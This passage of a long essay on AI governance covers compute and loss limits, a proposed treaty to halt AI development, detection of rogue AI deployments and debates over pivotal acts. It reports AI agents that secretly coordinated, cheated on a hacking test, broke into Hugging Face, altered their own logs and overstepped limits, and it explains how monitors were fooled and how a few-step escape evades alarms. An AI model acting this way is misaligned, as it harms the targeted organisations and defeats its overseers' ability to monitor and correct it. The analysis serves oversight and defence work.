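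Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

There may be little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. At that pace, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. This rate can't replace *r* in the formula, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, but it suggests that estimates of efficiency based on older models could be too low.

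In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute alone. But loss misses everything a model learns in post-training. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, thezvi points out, though the models became far more capable. In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and also noted that loss ignores reinforcement learning.

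Loss limits also depend on developers' cooperation, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but can't calculate a model's loss without access to the model. This makes loss limits useful for agreements among willing companies but much less useful against a company that refuses to take part.

### Improving and running published models

A developer can improve a model substantially without training a new base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 through post-training alone. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model solved 105 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Two leading American models did better, solving 216 and 181, but a limit on new pretraining runs would not have prevented GLM-5.3's improvement.

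A regulator could count the computing power used in post-training towards a model's total, as California does. But that only helps if the total exceeds the threshold, and the count gets complicated if one group trains the base model and another improves it.

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Processing *T* tokens with the finished model takes about 2*NT*. The share of the training compute that a job needs is therefore

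2*NT*/6*ND* = *T*/3*D*.

AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens for an attack on a simulated company network. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, processing that many tokens takes about 1/450,000 of the compute used to train it. A compute limit low enough to prevent such an attack would also prevent an enormous amount of ordinary computing.

People don't necessarily need expensive hardware to run a large model. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. A program called colibri can therefore keep some of the model in memory and read the rest from disk as needed. This lets GLM-5.2 run, though slowly, on a computer with about 25 gigabytes of memory.

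Compute governance has almost no effect on one person using a published model. It can still limit how many copies someone runs and how fast, since a hundred thousand agents working at full speed would need a large data centre. That could help against a takeover attempt that depends on many AI systems acting together. It would not help much if a few answers from one model were enough to make a pathogen. To prevent that, governments would have to stop the developer from training the model or from publishing it.

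### Chinese chips and training in many places

A rival state can try to make its own chips. Huawei already designs AI processors, and Chinese factories produce them, but those factories can't buy the best chipmaking equipment. The proposed Match Act would target this weakness by pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict both sales and maintenance of such equipment.

Strict controls may backfire in the long run. Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls give countries an incentive to build their own supply chains. Export controls could slow Chinese developers for several years while giving China more reason to create a chip industry that American rules can't restrict. A temporary delay could still be worth the later loss of influence if the most dangerous period for AI is in the next few years.

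Training across several sites can also weaken the controls. Developers normally keep their chips close together because the chips constantly exchange results, but newer methods let each site work alone for a while and share updates only occasionally. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, that took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or about 1/1,700 of California's threshold. The method worked for this model, but that doesn't establish that it would work for the largest ones.

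The new export rule nominally covers distributed training, because it counts data centres that share a workload as one. But a developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies through different subsidiaries, and the companies might not realise they were contributing to the same training run. Distributed training still requires large numbers of chips, 7,000 in this example, so a complete register of chips and customers might reveal the pattern.

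### An off switch for AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon, wants governments to be able to stop AI development everywhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an Off Switch from a Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for restricting dangerous AI worldwide. The Halt is the decision to use it, which would stop frontier development until researchers have good reason to think it can continue safely, possibly for decades.

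A government can support building the ability to halt advanced AI development without supporting a halt. Even a government that thinks the danger is small might want the world to be able to stop if new evidence appeared. The same controls could also help prevent terrorists from getting dangerous AI.

Barnett and Scher compare an Off Switch and Halt with three other plans: continuing with light regulation, a US government project that races to develop advanced AI and then controls everyone else's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of losing control as low under an Off Switch and Halt, medium under the standoff and high under the other two. They based these ratings on their own judgement and assumed that countries would manage to build the switch.

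MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and put runs above 10<sup>22</sup> under supervision. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup>, making it harder to improve an existing model in the way Z.ai did. Governments would track advanced chips and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

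The draft's numbers fit together fairly well at first. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip, someone secretly using 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a banned training run. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 18 days. This is why the draft would also ban some AI research, including work on more efficient training.

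The treaty would start with the United States and China, which have the most capable developers. It would also need the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A country with few chips and no way to make more would matter less at first, but developers could move there to avoid the treaty's limits if members let it buy chips.

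Countries that refused to join would lose access to members' AI chips. If one of them seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could take stronger action against it, including sabotage as a last resort. Although membership would be voluntary, the treaty would therefore be partly compulsory in effect. MIRI justifies these measures by arguing that a single project outside the treaty could endanger everyone, which is premise 3 of the argument against partial control. Someone who rejects that premise has much less reason to accept threats against non-members.

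Even if every country joined the treaty, people would still have the models they had already downloaded. The treaty could keep those models from getting much better and limit how many copies anyone ran, so it would work best if countries signed it before a model capable of causing a catastrophe became public.

### Could governments build it, and who would control it?

The most obvious objection is political, because the United States and China are competing to lead in AI. Huang told the Senate that America had to win. Barnett and Scher admit that an Off Switch would be difficult to build. They reply that governments should start building it before agreeing to use it, because a crisis might create the political will to stop but leave no time to install the equipment or train the inspectors.

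Verification could also reduce the need for trust, but inspectors would find it technically difficult because the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. Sastry and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving monitoring, which would let a government check what a data centre is doing without seeing all of its data or code. They warn that some of the mechanisms they describe still need fundamental research.

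Some current American measures, including location checks and customer records, could become part of such a system, but they could also make a treaty harder to reach. If the United States can locate Nvidia's chips, and perhaps one day disable them, China has good reason to avoid them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. A system run jointly by both countries might be more acceptable, but each would have to let foreign inspectors near some of its most sensitive computers.

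A harder objection to answer is that limiting access to compute could concentrate power. Those who control access to large amounts of it have great influence over the economy and perhaps over politics. A government could deny chips to its critics, or a few large companies could help write rules that keep competitors out. The current export rule already exempts some shipments to American-headquartered companies in countries where other companies need a licence.

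One safeguard Sastry and colleagues propose against this risk is multiparty control, in which no party can approve a dangerous training run alone. For example, a run might need approval from three of five independent bodies. No single body could then block a rival or secretly allow a favoured company to proceed. The protection disappears if the same government controls three of the five.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk that harmful values or a lasting dictatorship become entrenched as medium under a Halt, medium under light regulation, and high under a US project to dominate AI. The comparison is persuasive against the US project, which would give one country both the most advanced AI and control over everyone else's. It is less persuasive against light regulation, because a Halt's worldwide system for restricting compute would be a powerful tool if the wrong people took it over, and light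 regulation creates no such tool.

Sastry and colleagues recommend regulating only industrial-scale computing, partly to protect privacy and limit the power of regulators. This limit becomes harder to keep as AI gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be matched with 10<sup>22</sup> in four years. A single server with eight H100 chips could perform that many operations in about five weeks. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary businesses and universities or accept that many more people could train a dangerous model.

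## Detecting rogue deployments

Detection addresses premise 4, that nothing would stop an uncontrolled system in time. It is meant for the systems that will run despite voluntary safeguards and limits on computing power. If somebody notices a dangerous deployment while it is small, whoever controls the hardware can switch it off. That requires someone who can see the agents and someone who can stop them, and outside the leading laboratories there may be neither.

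### Two meanings of "rogue deployment"

Buck Shlegeris introduced the term "rogue deployment" in 2024, in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, for any deployment of a developer's model in which the developer's safety measures are absent. Examples include an AI hacking its own data centre to run unobserved, a thief running a stolen model on other hardware, and an employee skipping the safety steps out of laziness. METR used the term differently in 2026, for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

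| Case | Rogue for Shlegeris? | Rogue for METR? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself to an outside server and runs there unseen | Yes | Yes |
| An employee runs the company's model without its monitor | Yes | Probably not, since a person is running it |
| A thief runs a stolen model without safeguards | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Someone knowingly runs a downloaded model without safeguards | Arguably | No |

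The last case is only arguably a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense, because he was writing about a developer whose measures should cover every use of its model. No such measures exist for published weights.

That case also makes premise 2 hard to deny. A search for agents that have slipped away from their operators will miss an unsafeguarded agent that someone starts on purpose. For example, AI Central's *Agents Attack* reports that in the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, the attackers' agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. After breaching their first targets, the agents moved on by themselves to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. This may have looked to the victims much like an AI out of control, but the attackers had launched the agents and presumably approved of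 what they did.

Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments because starting one is much easier than causing a catastrophe. Unless AI systems are far more capable than people, they would need a great many actions to gain dangerous amounts of wealth, weapons or influence, and safety measures have some chance of catching each action. If every action has an independent probability *q* of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in *n* actions is

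1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is 0.1%, a plan of 5,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of raising an alarm. But an AI that could escape its monitors in 20 actions would have only a 2% chance of raising an alarm while doing so, and could then carry out the rest of the plan unwatched.

He also separates internal rogue deployments, which run in the developer's own data centre, from external ones on hardware the developer doesn't control. He thinks internal ones might be much harder to prevent. A company can limit how much data leaves its data centre, which makes stealing a large model difficult, but agents that do AI research need access to the company's computers. But internal deployments are easier to end, because the company knows where the data centre is and can shut it down.

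Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to contain them. Sourbut considers full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Detection depends heavily on whether an agent has broken out or fully escaped. An agent that has only broken out still runs on its developer's computers, so the developer has records of what it did and can cut it off. After a full escape, the developer would have no such records and couldn't cut the agent off. Infiltration would be a different problem because an AI in a trusted position could do harm with access that people had given it.

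### What METR found inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

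As for means, the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least when the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

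An AI's opportunity to start a rogue deployment depended on the companies' monitors, which had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private, while the best models of the time could not do such hard work without writing out their reasoning. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought those models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

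The reassuring half of METR's conclusion relies heavily on models reasoning in text that a monitor can read. It would be much weaker if developers built models that could plan at length without producing such text. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

METR's conclusion also assumes that the company starts an active investigation. OpenAI had reasons to start one in June 2026 but did not understand them until late July.

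### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test ExploitGym. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got one often looked for a way to cheat. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided the work and gave each other assignments.

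About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a secondary goal. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part anyway.

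The agents also acted much faster than people responded. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of its servers in under 13 hours.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving each other messages during training; some reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
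| 26–27 June | Took over a shared internal service and scanned the network | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After a second alert, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaws it had found |
| 7–8 July | Got out to the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests |
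| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | After another alert, OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the attack |

OpenAI made the connection 23 days after the first alert and nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack. It knew an AI agent had been inside its systems, but the security company ElcomSoft notes that Hugging Face could not tell which model the agent was running on or who was operating it.

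The two companies traced the attack to OpenAI partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which had no apparent link to Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation, and the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its records. Hugging Face might eventually have made the connection on its own, but probably not as quickly.

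OpenAI's security tools raised alarms in June and early July, so the failure was mostly in how people interpreted them. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In the formula above, a high *q* achieves little if the person who receives the alarm lets the test continue.

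The test environment also lacked monitoring that OpenAI already had. The company offers its customers a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records of the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The experiments were preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but they suggest that fairly ordinary monitoring could have exposed the attack early.

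METR and Greenblatt did not assess OpenAI's detection, because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. They found such an incident hard to reconstruct afterwards. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse them. The AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

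METR also found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every alteration it found was a small test, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out larger alterations that it had missed. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two may be describing different logs, but the disagreement matters because a monitor that reads a false record could mistake a dangerous action for a harmless one. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which again seems to be the best place to catch them.

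The incident only partly fits METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI's staff had launched the agents and knew they were running, but they did not know the agents were working together or attacking another company. In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out of one company's systems and into another's without fully escaping, so OpenAI could still stop them once it understood what they were doing.

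Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not detect their own agents' break-ins as they happened, according to Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*. Those break-ins came to light through a later review of 141,000 test runs and a warning from a testing partner. Even AISI, whose job is to test dangerous models, learned only when it investigated that agents in its tests had targeted real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that some of these agents, running on Anthropic's Mythos, had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies, according to a headline quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). These organisations have some of the world's best AI specialists and could read their agents' records. A small firm that runs a downloaded model and keeps no logs would probably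 do worse at detecting rogue agents.

### Signs visible from outside

Outsiders cannot read the logs of a system that runs on private hardware, so they have to look for the traces it leaves when it obtains computing power, sends data or attacks something.

Computing power usually costs money, so **cloud and payment records** are an obvious place to start. A cloud provider knows who is renting its chips, for how long and how they pay. But an escaped AI that rents a few servers through a shell company might look like a small start-up, and checks on customers and chip locations target much larger amounts of computing power. These records are probably most useful to an investigator who already has a lead, such as an account name from another attack.

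Stolen computing power leaves even less evidence, because the victim gets the bill. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three separate operators hijacking what they took to be other people's AI servers to power hacking tools and similar work. With a real victim, the only financial sign might be an unexpectedly high bill.

**Network traffic** can reveal more. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training an experimental agent called ROME when it began to mine cryptocurrency on chips meant for its training. They discovered this through a burst of security alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The alerts included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. Security teams have looked for mining traffic for years, but they would find it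 harder to pick out an agent that writes code, sends emails and visits websites, since ordinary software does these things too. Encryption also hides the content of most messages, although an observer can often see which computers are communicating and how much data they send.

Traffic between AI systems with many different owners is even harder to interpret. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares the messages that OpenAI's agents left for each other with the email, chat and shared documents that connect people's personal AI assistants. Green thinks these assistants could pass harmful instructions to one another in the same way, like a computer worm. Each owner might then see only one odd message and not the wider pattern.

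**Decoys**, which security researchers call honeypots, are systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so every visitor is suspect. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early decoy for detecting AI agents. The decoy gives visitors hidden instructions that a language model might follow, and measures how quickly they respond. Of the 8.1 million hacking attempts it recorded, only eight looked like possible AI agents. When agents are this rare, the test has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other attempts, it would raise about 81 false alarms alongside the eight. This problem should have eased, because attackers now use agents much more.

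Decoys work best against agents that attack indiscriminately. Suppose one in every 10,000 systems an agent can reach is a decoy. An agent that probes 20,000 of them at random has an 86% chance of touching at least one. An agent that probes 21, the number of government systems the attackers mapped in Taiwan, has a 0.2% chance. An organisation can improve those odds by placing decoys inside its own network.

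A decoy also reacts to what an agent does, regardless of who sent it, so it can catch the deliberate users whom METR's definition leaves out. The operators Zenity caught were people, not escaped AI systems. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an agent instructed to work through more than 2,000 steps against a French shopping site without asking permission. Repeated retry commands suggested that somebody was directing it in real time. Without such clues, a decoy's owner may know that an agent is attacking but not whether anyone is controlling it.

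### When the operator or its government won't help

OpenAI and Hugging Face both have American offices, and they wanted to help each other. An investigator can't count on those conditions, and loses some signals if the operator refuses to cooperate and more if the government of the country where the system runs also refuses.

| Signal | Who has it | Operator refuses | Host government also refuses |
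|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' reasoning and action logs | Developer or operator | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Cloud and payment records | Cloud providers and banks | A court may be able to order their release | Only records held abroad remain |
| Network traffic | Network companies | Mostly remains | Only traffic that leaves the country remains |
| Decoys | Whoever set them up | Remain | Remain |
| Records of attacks | Victims | Remain | Remain, except for victims in that country |

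The most informative signal is therefore the first to disappear. The remaining signals tend to come late, because they appear only after the agents have started to act against somebody else. An AI that helped its operator design a pathogen on private hardware might produce no outside signal until the operator ordered materials, so detection is a much weaker answer to premise 4 in that case than it is for hacking.

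Victims could learn more from their records by pooling them. AI Central reports that in August 2026 more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared system for tracking and reporting rogue agents. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence for days, and a shared list of suspicious accounts might have helped them combine it sooner. Such a list would not need the operator's help, but victims would have to be willing to admit that someone had broken in.

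### Acting on an alarm

Detection reduces harm only if someone can act on what they find. OpenAI was in about the best position possible to act, since the agents were running on its own computers. On 20 July it stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July it thought it had shut down every system using the family of research models involved, but six days later it found another version still running. On 19 July, agents from a different model had also found material left over from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access.

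A government can also make a developer switch off a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, according to AI Central, and lifted the order 18 days later. The developer could not carry out such an order for weights that people had already downloaded or stolen.

If an AI could copy itself from server to server, the delay and the incomplete clean-up would become much more serious. Suppose the number of copies doubled every three days. It would grow 16-fold in 12 days, the time between the launch of OpenAI's agents on 8 July and their identification. If responders then removed 90% of the copies, the number would return to its previous level in ten days, so finding most of the copies would not be enough. Nobody has seen an AI spread like this, and a shortage of suitable hardware would slow it down.

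Governments would also have to work out who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Participants played senior US national security officials during a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they had no information about who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

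The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for a forceful response, perhaps including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China could therefore start a conflict with the country whose help the United States most needed. The participants also noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing.

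The exercise is better evidence that attribution matters than that it is difficult, because the organisers deliberately withheld the answer. Current and former officials also filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of the difficulty, because two friendly companies needed four days after the public announcement to identify the source. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, identifying the source might have depended on whether Beijing responded through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September.

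Participants suggested some measures that make sense whoever is responsible for the attack: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice, and said the United States had not planned for it.

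In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what options would remain if an AI had already spread worldwide and posed an imminent threat to humanity. He assesses three countermeasures that the United States could in theory use quickly and alone.

- **Nuclear explosions high above the ground** would create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, many data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. The power grid that people depend on might not survive, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for a first strike.
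- **Shutting down the internet** could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. It would also severely disrupt essential services, and the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely.
- **Releasing specialised AI** to hunt down the rogue system or get in its way would do less damage elsewhere. But this is speculative, might fail against a sophisticated opponent, and could create a second AI that nobody controls.

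Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. Local measures work only while the AI is in places people can identify and reach, so he emphasises planning with other countries beforehand and preventing a worldwide spread.

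## Proposals for one actor to stop all the others

Preventing a dangerous AI from spreading is easier than hunting it down afterwards, and the most drastic way to do so is a pivotal act, which stops everyone else from building or running one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, introduced the term and uses it more broadly, for good events that drastically improve humanity's chances. In one standard example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. This wouldn't stop any rival by itself, but each copy could do 27 years of AI safety work in a day.

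### Why a safe project might have to act

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from June 2022. It has four steps.

1. A project that builds a safe AGI doesn't stop anyone else from building an unsafe one.
2. Others will catch up, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms.
3. At least one of the others will build an AGI that destroys the world.
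4. Somebody therefore has to stop them while only one or a few actors have AGI.

Yudkowsky expected five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading actor gaining that ability. Open-weight models have recently caught up with the leading models in hacking within four to seven months, so the second step of his argument looks plausible, although hacking is a much lesser ability. The third step depends on his view that alignment is extremely hard. He thinks an agreement among the most powerful actors to hold back would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. MIRI now campaigns for a treaty that would attempt to stop both.

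Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI would build microscopic machines to find and destroy every GPU in the world, the chips that train and run most AI. He thought every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for mainstream politics, so he chose an example he could honestly say he didn't recommend. He calls it a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. The example is mainly useful for testing whether an alignment method would work on a system able to shut down every GPU. He thinks many proposals fail this test because the system would be either too weak to do it or too hard to align.

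Burning the existing GPUs would not be enough, because factories could make more. In one fuller version, the machines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU.

### The danger of an AI strong enough to do it

Yudkowsky argues that no AI could be both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop everyone else. The other projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the one trying to stop them. To defeat them, an AI would have to do things its own builders could not work out how to do. Such an AI could also kill everyone, so people would be safe only if its builders had aligned it. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working.

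The builders also couldn't let the AI practise burning all GPUs. AI systems normally learn from many failed attempts, but in this case other people would notice the first one. The AI would have to behave well the first time, in a situation very different from its training.

Control measures help little, because they limit what a system can do, and a pivotal act requires giving it access to other people's hardware worldwide. The developer could still insist on approving each step, but Redwood Research expects human overseers to fall too far behind very capable systems for this to work.

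Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *d* if nobody acts, and the act causes one with probability *m* but otherwise removes the danger. The act then reduces the total risk only if *m* is less than *d*. Yudkowsky thinks *d* is close to 100%, and wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out the act with a slightly less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Someone who puts *d* at 10% should reject those odds, because the act would make a catastrophe about five times as likely. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts is therefore about how dangerous the world would be without one.

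The people deciding would also have to rely on their own estimate of *m*, which exposes them to the unilateralist's curse. If five projects could attempt the act, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its AGI safe enough, there would be a 41% chance that at least one went ahead by mistake.

### What the plan does to rivals

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed in 2022 that AGI could cause human extinction and that someone would probably build an unsafe one if the world let them. But he didn't think this meant the first project with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down the others. By force he meant, for example, hacking into competitors' systems, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, or threatening to do so. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured a plan like this.

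His main objection is that planning the act does harm in the years before it. A company that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people who can accept that plan. Other organisations won't trust it, and as it grows, its employees may stop trusting each other. Some will leave and reveal the plan. Competitors will then fear for their property, and perhaps their physical safety, and will have more reason to reach AGI first. If the company does build a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop it.

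In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two teams with unknown capabilities and *μ* = 1 both choose full safety as long as enmity is 0.5 or less. If each team learns that the other intends to destroy it, and enmity rises to 1, both cut their safety level to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

Critch also thought the company wouldn't have to do everything alone. On the way to AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential people who had doubted the danger. They could then help bring in regulation. He wanted humanity to have some means of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he didn't want AGI developers to plan to build such devices themselves.

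One critic replied that demonstrating a danger often isn't enough, and gave the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned this research, even though its risk is much easier to understand than the risk from AI and there is no giant economic incentive to continue it. Yudkowsky told Critch to get the research banned first, and said they could then discuss the much harder case of AI.

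The critic who had raised gain-of-function research also said that Critch had listed the downsides of planning a pivotal act without comparing it with the alternative. The critic thought one group acting alone was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together, even after allowing for how rivals would react. Critch answered that people who thought this were judging the act in isolation and ignoring the harm done by the years of preparation for it.

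Events in 2026 partly support Critch. AI companies showed outsiders some alarming capabilities, and governments reacted. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and six American companies signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. But neither step prevents anyone from training a more powerful model, and his critics expected that prevention to be the hard part.

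A more practical objection was that, after burning the world's GPUs, the project would face furious governments that could arrest its staff, seize its AGI and rebuild the factories. To prevent this, the project would need an AGI that could defeat every country's military or persuade every government to go along, so it would more or less have to become a world government. One defender suggested that an AGI could avoid provoking governments by using propaganda, or by releasing machines that destroyed GPUs and did little else. The objector thought people would soon design chips that the machines didn't recognise as GPUs.

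### A process instead of an act

Critch later suggested aiming for the same result through a pivotal process, in which many institutions and countries each make part of the change. He considers this safer because it can happen piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. One of his examples is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become much more secure and a worldwide network of pulse emitters would physically shut down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI agents.

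Yudkowsky thought this sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are.

Yudkowsky's questions are good, and an emitter network that covered the whole world would need a great deal of central power. But a gradual process still has the advantage of a trial period, which a pivotal act lacks. If the emitters in one country started destroying hospital computers, other countries could refuse to install them.

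Another participant welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as taboo. If such an act turned out to be necessary, people who had never been able to discuss it would have to plan it in a hurry. This participant also pointed out that a precaution that is harmless in itself can still lead to harm. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk from faulty tests, but the shortage of testing did much more damage. Extra procedures at the most careful AI project could similarly delay it until a careless one overtook it.

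Someone else argued that looking for one decisive action makes people overlook gradual ones, such as a programme that gets 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. They put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2% to 5%. If 20% of the remaining careless developers reformed each year, about a third would still be careless after five years. That would be a large improvement if developers' risks add up, but would achieve little if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

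### Whether the act would buy lasting time

An act that only destroys hardware might not delay other developers for long, because more efficient training would make up for the missing chips. Destroying 99% of the world's AI chips, with none replaced, would cause a delay of about two years if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, and about four years if it fell threefold. The delay could be longer because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, so efficiency might improve more slowly. It could also be shorter because people would start making new chips immediately.

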